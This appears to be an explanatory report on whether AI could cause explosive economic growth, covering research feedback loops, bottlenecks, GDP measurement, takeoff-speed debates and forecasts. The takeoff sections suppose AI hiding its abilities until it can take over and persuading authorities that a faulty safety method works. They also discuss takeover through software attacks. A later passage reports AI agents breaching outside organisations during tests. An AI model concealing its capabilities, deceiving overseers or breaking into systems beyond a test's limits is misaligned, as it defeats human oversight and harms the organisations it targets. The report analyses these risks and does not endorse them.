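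| β | Share of human tasks that machines must take over |
|---|---|
| 3 (whole US economy) | 67% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 12% |

A low threshold therefore also requires that new ideas stay fairly easy to find, as they have in computer chips. If σ is below 1, the machines' tasks make up a shrinking share of research costs as machines multiply, and k falls towards zero. Growth may accelerate for a while after automation passes the threshold, but it can't continue to accelerate unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

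If only AI research is automated, the feedback loop is weaker because the extra ideas do not bring in money for more computers. With σ still at 1 and AI doing a fraction f of the research, acceleration requires λf to be greater than β. AI would have to do more than about 83% of the research at the computer vision estimate of 1.2 for λ/β, and more than about 53% at the language model estimate of 1.89.

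Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a feedback loop through the economy, in which investment buys computing power, computing power produces more capable AI, and that AI automates more tasks and raises output, part of which is reinvested. In the accompanying paper, also called *GATE* (2025), ideas become harder to find over time and adjusting investment has costs. Even so, world output grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

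That scenario depends on spending that has not happened. In Epoch AI's simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch AI also warns that adding bottlenecks to a model until the growth rate looks reasonable can amount to choosing the answer in advance, but leaving them out affects the answer just as much.

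### Better AI researchers, or only more of them?

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity because that would imply that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much of that work a given amount of computing power produces.

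Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does far more work on the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same total amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures efficiency by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed level of performance, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires.

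He measures capability by the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts, using METR's data. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of the growth to better software. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, these figures give a ratio of 3.45, far above the required 1.

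| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs from across the published range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past rather than current AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

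The capability estimate is too high if some short tasks are also hard for AI. For example, a researcher may need only ten minutes to choose which question to study, but that choice may still be beyond an AI that can program for a day. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new systems.

### What AI research has to wait for

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much AI speeds up any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The table applies the formula for essential tasks to different values of each. A lower σ means stronger bottlenecks.

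| Share of research tasks AI performs | AI 10 times as productive, σ = 0.5 | AI 100 times as productive, σ = 0.5 | AI 10 times as productive, σ = 0.25 | AI 100 times as productive, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 4.5 times | 4.6 times |

If AI does 40% of the tasks, making it ten times better again hardly matters. At 99% it matters a great deal, but only if the bottlenecks are fairly weak.

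In AI research, the most obvious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. AIs that do research also need chips, so they may compete for them with their own experiments. If a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, a million AI researchers may choose and design those experiments better, but they cannot run more of them.

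Nobody knows how far better thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, and their results ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the number of experiments would not really stay at 1,000 a month. But growth at that pace depends on factories and power stations as well as on AI.

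The computing power available for training is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, once algorithms have improved beyond what a company's computers can exploit, further improvements don't help until it gets more computers. But researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of computers, they might instead look for improvements that work on a smaller scale.

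Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of its own development more than others. Suppose training requires two steps that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress may therefore look explosive for months and then stall.

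### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Raising the score by one point through better algorithms requires making them about 15% more efficient. The researchers estimate from past growth rates that this takes about 15% more research effort. So if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive, it supplies the extra effort needed for the next point.

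The actual gain in productivity seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

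That conclusion could change in either direction under other plausible assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Human labour is only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
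| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

The second row uses 2 times, the top of the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The third reflects an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Both seem more realistic than the fourfold figure taken at face value, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and faster staff still have to wait for computers. But an average over 16 points may hide a much larger recent gain, and one published estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year.

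According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. It has found no sustained twofold speed-up in its AI progress.

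These results fit together if the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. At σ = 0.5, even infinite productivity in 26% of tasks would make research only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would require AI to take over at least half of the tasks, and more if its productivity were finite. At the pace of the past six months, AI could reach that share soon, though researchers probably handed over the easiest tasks first.

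Evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months, though the share may have started close to zero. The growth shows that OpenAI's researchers find AI worth using, but not how much it speeds them up. The writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026).

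AI's judgement about research may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions by its researchers and by Claude. The company's Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for models from 2025. If AI keeps improving at such decisions, it could take over some of the tasks that now delay the others. A direct test would give similar research teams different amounts of AI help but the same computing for experiments, and compare what they discover.

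### What would reach medicine, energy and materials?

Faster progress in AI need not bring equally fast progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from *broad* ones useful across the economy. An AI could become extremely good at raising its own test scores without getting much better at running a hospital. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might solve old problems in mathematics and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields barely speed up. The acceleration could still spread to those fields if AI discovered, say, how to learn a new job from very few examples.

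Even a broadly capable AI would have to test its ideas. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that almost every stage of software development happens on a computer, so AI can run thousands of rounds of design and testing. New drugs and chips, however, require physical tests. AI research is mostly software, so its rate of progress is a poor guide to what AI could do for medicine.

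Suppose a new medicine takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials in patients. If AI does the laboratory work instantly, the medicine arrives after seven years instead of ten. Running more trials at once would produce more medicines, but each would still take seven years.

AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test than by choosing them faster. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and AI raises that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. This gain could be at most tenfold, if every drug worked. Reaching that limit would take a far better understanding of human biology, which requires experiments.

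Materials research may have more room for such gains. If a laboratory can make and test 100 new compounds a week and one in 1,000 is useful, it finds one useful compound about every ten weeks. If AI raised the success rate to one in ten, the laboratory would find ten a week with the same equipment. But before a battery maker can sell batteries that use a new compound, it has to learn how to produce the compound cheaply by the tonne and check that the battery still works after years of charging. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat and heavy use, though such tests may miss faults that develop slowly.

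In energy, AI could replace some prototypes of reactors and solar cells with simulations, at least where engineers already understand the physics well. Simulation helps less with problems like cracked welds or impure material from a supplier.

Automated laboratories could therefore matter as much as better reasoning. In a field where AI does 40% of the research tasks, robots that handle samples and run tests might raise its share to 90%. With σ at 0.5, that increase would speed up research far more than making the AI ten times as productive.

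## Could the world be transformed while GDP growth stays ordinary?

It could, in two ways. AI could improve people's lives in ways that GDP barely counts, or it could change who holds power and how safe everyone is before factories and hospitals work much differently. The second is most plausible for software attacks, which need little new equipment. It is less plausible for a lasting takeover of a country, whether by people or by AI.

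### What GDP leaves out

If free AI advice replaces a $200 consultation with a lawyer, GDP falls by $200 unless the client spends the money on something else, even if the AI's advice is better. Statisticians try to adjust for quality by comparing a product's price with its earlier price, but a new product has no earlier price, so they miss much of the gain from its arrival.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, argue that this gain is the main way life improves. Their example, quoted in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Faster, Please!), is Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. He died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More carriages would have done little for him, and he could not buy antibiotics at any price.

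GDP can also mislead in the other direction, with growth slowing because of an invention that makes people better off. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its productivity grows by 5% a year. Someone invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1% a year. As people get enough to eat, they spend a growing share of their income on music, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Without the invention, GDP would have kept growing by 5% and would eventually have been far higher, but people would have been worse off because the extra output would have been food they hardly wanted.

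In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further and reject GDP growth as a goal for AI. They argue that extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met, and that explosive growth could devastate the environment. Trammell and Jones agree that more of the same goods eventually adds almost nothing, but they think new goods can keep making life better.

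### Measuring the value of staying alive

Trammell and Jones propose to measure progress by what people will pay to stay alive. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. Then 10,000 workers receive an extra $10 million for one more expected death, and economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). If life gets better for any reason, including free software or cleaner air, people should be willing to pay more to stay alive.

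They would also pay more simply because they were richer and an extra dollar mattered less to them. To remove this effect, Trammell and Jones use

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + ρ − i

where lifetime utility is how good people expect the rest of their lives to be, ρ is how impatient they are and i is the interest rate. People who save sensibly let the value of an extra dollar fall by i − ρ a year, so the formula subtracts that amount.

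In slides from March 2026, marked preliminary, Trammell and Jones apply this to the United States from 1940 to 2024. The VSL grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars, ρ is 1% and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. The usual method, which assumes a given amount of consumption always brings the same satisfaction, gives only a doubling.

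The result is fragile because a one-point error in the interest rate changes the estimated growth of utility by one point a year. If the rate is set four points above that on short-term government debt, the method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the main estimate, lifetime utility fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, when the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone spread. Either those technologies did less for people than most would guess, or the method cannot yet measure such gains reliably. As Faster, Please! notes, the VSL could also rise because people fear death more, for example if fewer believe in heaven.

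If the sevenfold figure is right, the usual method understated improvement by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That adds up to a great deal over a lifetime, but an error that size would not hide a transformation within a few years.

Medicine could produce a larger gap. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on growth, and raises the possibility of several extra decades of healthy life. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If AI helped to halve that rate, the benefit would be worth $45,000 per person per year, or roughly half of GDP per person, assuming a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. This estimate is too high, because most of those who die are old and would gain fewer years than the average worker, but even a fifth of it would be a huge improvement, and most of that would not show up in GDP.

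### How slow is a slow takeoff?

A transformation could also start with a change in who holds power. People who worry about this often disagree about whether there would be any economic warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there probably would be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one year, and will double in eight years before it first doubles in two. Output now doubles about every 25 years.

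Christiano calls this a *slow takeoff*, but it is slow only compared with a faster one. An economy must grow 9% a year to double in eight years, and 19% a year to double in four. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Christiano reasons that developers can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine first, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative machine would still be very useful. Governments would then have years to prepare while the upheaval was obvious. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

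Steady progress in AI could fail his test too. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into AI-driven output and everything else. Suppose AI-driven output quadruples every year while the rest stays at 100.

| Year | AI-driven output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100.2 | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100.8 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 103.1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 9% |
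| 4 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 5 | 200 | 300 | 100% |

Total output doubles in the fifth year, after rising by only half over the previous four. A four-year doubling would come first only if AI-driven output grew a little less than threefold a year. The example assumes that AI's output adds to all other output. If the two are complements, as in weak-link models, AI's output loses value as it becomes abundant, and the jump comes later or not at all. Even in the additive example, growth of 9% and then 33% gives about two years' warning.

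### Yudkowsky's ordinary years

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects no warning from GDP growth. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". The 5% was a rough figure. He argued that GDP tends to stay on its path until an AI can leave that path altogether, for instance by building microscopic machines that nobody can stop.

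Yudkowsky gave several reasons why weaker AI would not noticeably raise GDP before stronger AI transformed the world. Regulators can delay useful products for years. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would gain little while approval took months. A hostile AI would not need regulators' approval. It might also hide its abilities and have good reason to do nothing until it could conceal all of its plans rather than 95% of them, so a small improvement in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour. More generally, Yudkowsky denied that a machine with 95% of the necessary technology must have even 10% of the effect, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built nothing like a nuclear plant.

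Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies deliberately make AI useful. Programming tools since 2022 support him on this point, because autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents each found customers before the next arrived. But economic growth has stayed close to normal despite these tools, as we would expect if Yudkowsky is right about slow adoption. None of this shows whether AI will cross a threshold where it suddenly becomes able to do catastrophic harm.

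### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo makes a broader argument that does not depend on a sudden leap in ability. He cares about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Certain AI abilities would speed up the economy after a delay, and certain abilities would bring about the point of no return after a delay. Nobody has shown that the abilities are the same or that the delays are equally long, so either event could come years before the other.

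Several of his scenarios depend on how much AI costs and how long it takes to affect the whole economy. To speed up overall growth, AI has to be cheaper than people in a great many jobs, and firms need time to design and test products and build factories. A single system that costs $1 million a day would be too expensive to replace ordinary office workers, but a political faction might find it worth the price as a secret strategist. If its makers had used a faulty safety method, the system might only have to persuade the authorities that the method worked and that the critics were paranoid, rather than defeat anyone. Many respected people would probably be saying the same thing already. In other scenarios, governments hoard the best AI instead of selling it, or AI propaganda leaves the public unable to agree on what is true.

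Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, objected that growth was already rising by 1700, since the world's population was growing twice as fast as before. But population growth had risen from 0.09% to 0.18% a year, a change few people alive at the time could have noticed. Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries would give earlier warning than world GDP.

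He also considers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so the economy should accelerate first. He answers that by the time AI can automate, say, 30% of human tasks, it may also be able to do something irreversible. But if tasks that make up 30% of costs became free and every firm took advantage, output would rise by 43% at σ = 0.5, which GDP would certainly show. His answer therefore depends on firms adopting AI slowly, which would leave more time for something irreversible to happen before growth accelerates. Slow adoption is also why others expect a modest multiplier.

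Kokotajlo does not claim that the point of no return must come first. He would rather track small failures that serve as warnings, how widely people recognise the danger, and how many separate projects are close to the most advanced. He also thinks the market value of the leading AI companies is a better guide than GDP.

### One broken link is enough

Weak links hold back the benefits of AI, but Jones argues that they may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can do great damage. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals failed in the cold. Jones also gives the examples of supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic and chipmakers' dependence on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

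The production function from the free-software calculation shows how lopsided the effects are. The table varies only the amount of an essential input with a 2% share of costs.

| Change to the input | Effect on output, σ = 0.5 | Effect on output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | +2% | +0.9% |
| Falls by half | −2% | −3% |
| Falls by 90% | −15% | −51% |
| Falls by 99% | −66% | −95% |

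An attack reduces output only while the damage lasts. If it cut output by 51% for a week, the country would lose about 1% of a year's GDP, and backup systems would reduce that loss. But an attacker who could do this repeatedly, or destroy equipment that takes a year to replace, could cancel out years of gains from cheap software. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the podcast *Our AI future from abundance to apocalypse*, he adds the electric grid.

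AI systems have already breached outside organisations while American growth was still about 2% a year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three more breaches, which its models carried out during badly configured tests.

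These incidents show that AI can cause trouble outside the laboratory before it visibly raises growth, but not that it can seize power. Human hackers break into companies too, and nobody lost control of a country. The breaches also fit Kokotajlo's idea of a warning, so the public can get one while GDP looks normal. They count slightly against Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that hides until it can win, although we would not have heard about a system that hid successfully.

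GDP also leaves out the risk of a future disaster. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones uses the value of a statistical life to compare risk with growth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If free cognitive work raised everyone's income by 19% for 20 years, each person would gain nearly four years' income in total. An added 4% chance of death would roughly cancel that gain, even without counting future generations.

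### Would taking power need factories too?

Those who expect a multiplier can reply that a takeover would face the same bottlenecks as economic growth. A robot army needs the same mines, chip factories and power stations as a robot workforce. New weapons need prototypes and tests, and Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would presumably need a great many. AI runs on chips in data centres, which depend on electricity, spare parts and technicians. Kokotajlo mentions that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, but Cortés relied on many thousands of local allies, and a hostile AI would need allies too.

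This reply is convincing for anything that requires industrial build-up. If a government or an AI were building enough machines to overpower the world, energy use and equipment orders should rise long before it succeeded, though a secretive state might hide some of the increase.

It is much weaker for attacks through software. The networks already exist, copies of an attacking program cost little, and an attacker needs only one opening that the defenders have failed to close. AI can help defenders find weaknesses first, but a hospital or water company may take months to install the fix. Ruling a country is still far harder than damaging it, because one failed link can stop a power grid, while a ruler has to keep nearly all the links working, including those that supply the data centres. The asymmetry that Jones describes therefore makes sudden damage more likely but does little to make a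 lasting takeover easier.

Persuasion lies somewhere in between. It needs no factories, and a persuader may have to convince only a few officials. But those officials have limited time, others compete for their attention, and someone still has to carry out their orders. The greater danger may come from people who already run a government or a large company, since they have the buildings, the equipment and the legal authority. Such leaders have always needed the cooperation of thousands of clerks, analysts and police, some of whom may refuse. AI could do much of their desk work, and the change would hardly register in GDP.

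## What do forecasters expect, and what does the economy show so far?

Most forecasters expect AI to add less than one percentage point a year to American growth by 2030, although many of them expect AI to improve a great deal. Some AI company leaders expect it to add more than ten times as much. The economy is still growing by about 2% a year, but that does not show who is right, because even a very rapid transformation would be hard to see in national statistics at first.

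### From 2% a year to 30%

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Economists already disagreed before capable AI agents existed. In spring 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 extra points a year, while Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8, according to a draft table in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

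The forecasts that governments and banks use for planning are lower. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth of under 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs projects just over 2%, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*. Goldman's two figures can both be right if the gain from AI comes late or makes up for weaker growth from other sources. Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas gave a central forecast of 2.1% annual growth per person for ten years, according to Thornhill's *Who's right about AI*. They also plotted a scenario in which AI causes human extinction and GDP falls to zero.

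Dario Amodei's figure of 10–15% growth does not come from a comparable calculation. He has said there is no scientific way to tell whether it should be 5%, 10% or 15%, according to *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* in the Czech newspaper e15. Elon Musk made a more specific guess in September 2026, saying he expected AI to roughly double American growth in 2027, according to the Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

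For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year.

| Forecaster | Date | Growth per year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | 2025–26 | 2.5% | Median forecast for US GDP by 2030 |
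| Karger and colleagues, experts | 2025–26 | about 4% | The same economy if AI progress is rapid |
| Musk | September 2026 | 4% | US GDP in 2027 |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4–5% | A reasonable baseline, not a forecast |
| Amodei | by September 2026 | 10–15% | What AI could do, with no fixed date |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 30% or more | What could happen within a decade |

These figures measure different things. Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe what could happen, while a respondent who gives a median forecast thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below it. Musk's figure covers a single year, and a construction boom could produce one year of 4% growth even if AI did none of the work people do now.

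For MacAskill's side to win its bet with Moll's, growth must be faster than most of Amodei's range. If output per person grew by 12% every year, it would double in about six years, but MacAskill's side would still lose because no year reached 15%. The odds are also an imperfect guide to what the two sides believe. If the side betting on fast growth wins, it will collect the money in a much richer country, where the money may matter less to it, so it may want a better than 20% chance of winning before it accepts. MacAskill partly avoided this problem because, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll will give the $40,000 he owes if MacAskill wins to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

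### Do economists doubt the machines or the economy?

Economists could forecast modest growth because they expect modest AI, or because they think the economy would respond slowly even to very capable AI. To separate these explanations, Karger and colleagues asked people how likely each of three paths of AI progress was and what growth would follow from each. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the sample included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

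On the rapid path, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to early superintelligence with good robots added. Even then, the experts forecast growth of only about 4% a year, which would double the economy every 18 years instead of every 28. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of that fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

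So most of the gap between these experts and Aschenbrenner remains even when the experts assume rapid progress. Klement adds that the groups gave broadly similar probabilities to the three paths, but that people who expected rapid progress disagreed enormously about its economic effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's post of the same title, the economists give mostly physical and organisational reasons for limited growth. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and businesses need time to adopt new tools. Coey identifies these weak links as the main reason for the divide.

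The survey may overstate how much of the disagreement is about the economy, because people who seem to disagree about economics may be imagining AI with different abilities. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* mentions that the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn answers towards them, and that the rapid path may fall short of what the boldest forecasters have in mind. AI that surpasses people at many tasks is much less powerful than AI that surpasses them at all tasks. In the infinite-automation formula with σ at 0.5, unlimited productivity in 90% of tasks raises output tenfold, while unlimited productivity in every task removes the limit on output.

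In early 2024, however, interviews for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* showed less disagreement than expected about what human-level AI would do to the economy. But "human-level" there included robots that could fix a leaking toilet or look after a toddler, and whether anyone could build such robots soon was a separate dispute. A better survey would specify which jobs AI can do, what it costs and whether robots can do physical work, then ask respondents to forecast growth in each of the following five years.

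A median forecast also doesn't show small chances of extreme outcomes. Someone who sees a 5% chance of 30% growth and a 95% chance of 2.5% growth has a median forecast of 2.5%, but an average forecast of 3.9%. The median would still be 2.5% if that person gave MacAskill's side a 20% chance of winning its bet. Some of the economists mentioned extreme outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, including war, social collapse and so many people leaving work that GDP falls.

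A forecaster can therefore give a low central estimate and still be seriously concerned. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, signed a letter asking governments to prepare for a change "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

### Three scenarios from a company that sells AI

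Korinek and colleagues built their model to show which assumptions lead to which growth rates. It divides American workers into two groups. AI directly affects the 62% who work in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. It affects the rest, such as builders and electricians, only indirectly.

The user of the model first chooses what share of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks and how much it raises productivity when they do. To determine what happens to workers, the user also chooses how often AI does a task alone instead of assisting a person, and how many new tasks appear for people as AI takes over old ones. The table shows the values the economists chose for 2030 and the results.

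| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
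| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Most of the spread comes from multiplication. AI does 4% of all tasks in the modest scenario (20% of 20%) and 30% in the extreme one (60% of 50%). The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is then roughly

0.6 × share of tasks done with AI × a

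where 0.6 is labour's share of income and a is the natural logarithm of the productivity ratio, which is 0.30, 0.45 or 0.80. This gives TFP gains of about 0.7%, 3.2% and 14%, and the full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The formula is another version of cost share times improvement. None of the assumptions in the extreme scenario is even three times its substantial counterpart, but together they make the TFP gain more than four times as large.

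GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because the economy also acquires more machines and buildings. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock at the start of 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of GDP, and at that ratio the additional capital would be worth around $66 trillion. The modest scenario needs under $3 trillion. The Korea Times puts the current AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, which looks more like the modest scenario. Cheaper computers would reduce the cost of the extreme scenario, but companies would still have to build an enormous number of data centres and power stations in under four years.

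Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They reason that computing hardware attracts money from all over the world and takes only a year or two to build. If they make capital much harder to add, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%. The average wage is then 9% lower than it would be without AI, instead of 10% higher.

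Even with the easier supply of capital, workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario, because their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, and these changes roughly cancel out. Cognitive workers together earn 31% less, counting those who lose their jobs, and other workers together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. A yearly transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' loss.

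These scenarios aren't forecasts. Anthropic, which published them, makes money when businesses adopt AI. The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes, which could lower output, and progress in robotics, which could raise it. Brown (2026) points out in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that it also omits political opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development.

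Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* points out that this is the extreme scenario, not a prediction. Clark said the figure sounded far-fetched but thought it followed from the technology continuing to improve. In the model, however, reaching it also requires people to use AI for 60% of the tasks it can affect, up from about 10% in mid-2026.

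Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, including building a working software product, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Korinek and colleagues fed each person's answers into the model, and the median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI. This is close to the substantial scenario, but respondents did not forecast GDP themselves. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions required for the model. Respondents also disagreed widely about how much time AI would save. About 30% expected it to save none, even on tasks that suited it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

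### Tools or agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, looks further ahead, to 2045. In its "Tool World" scenario, AI helps workers and researchers but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do their jobs at least as well as they can and can copy itself. Agent World goes beyond early superintelligence, because its AI replaces people in all kinds of work.

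Sytsma simulated both worlds many times with different assumptions. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045, its GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large as the other world's. That average is misleading because in a few simulations Agent World's economy became thousands of times larger or more. The median lead of 2.6 points, if it held steady, would make its GDP only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

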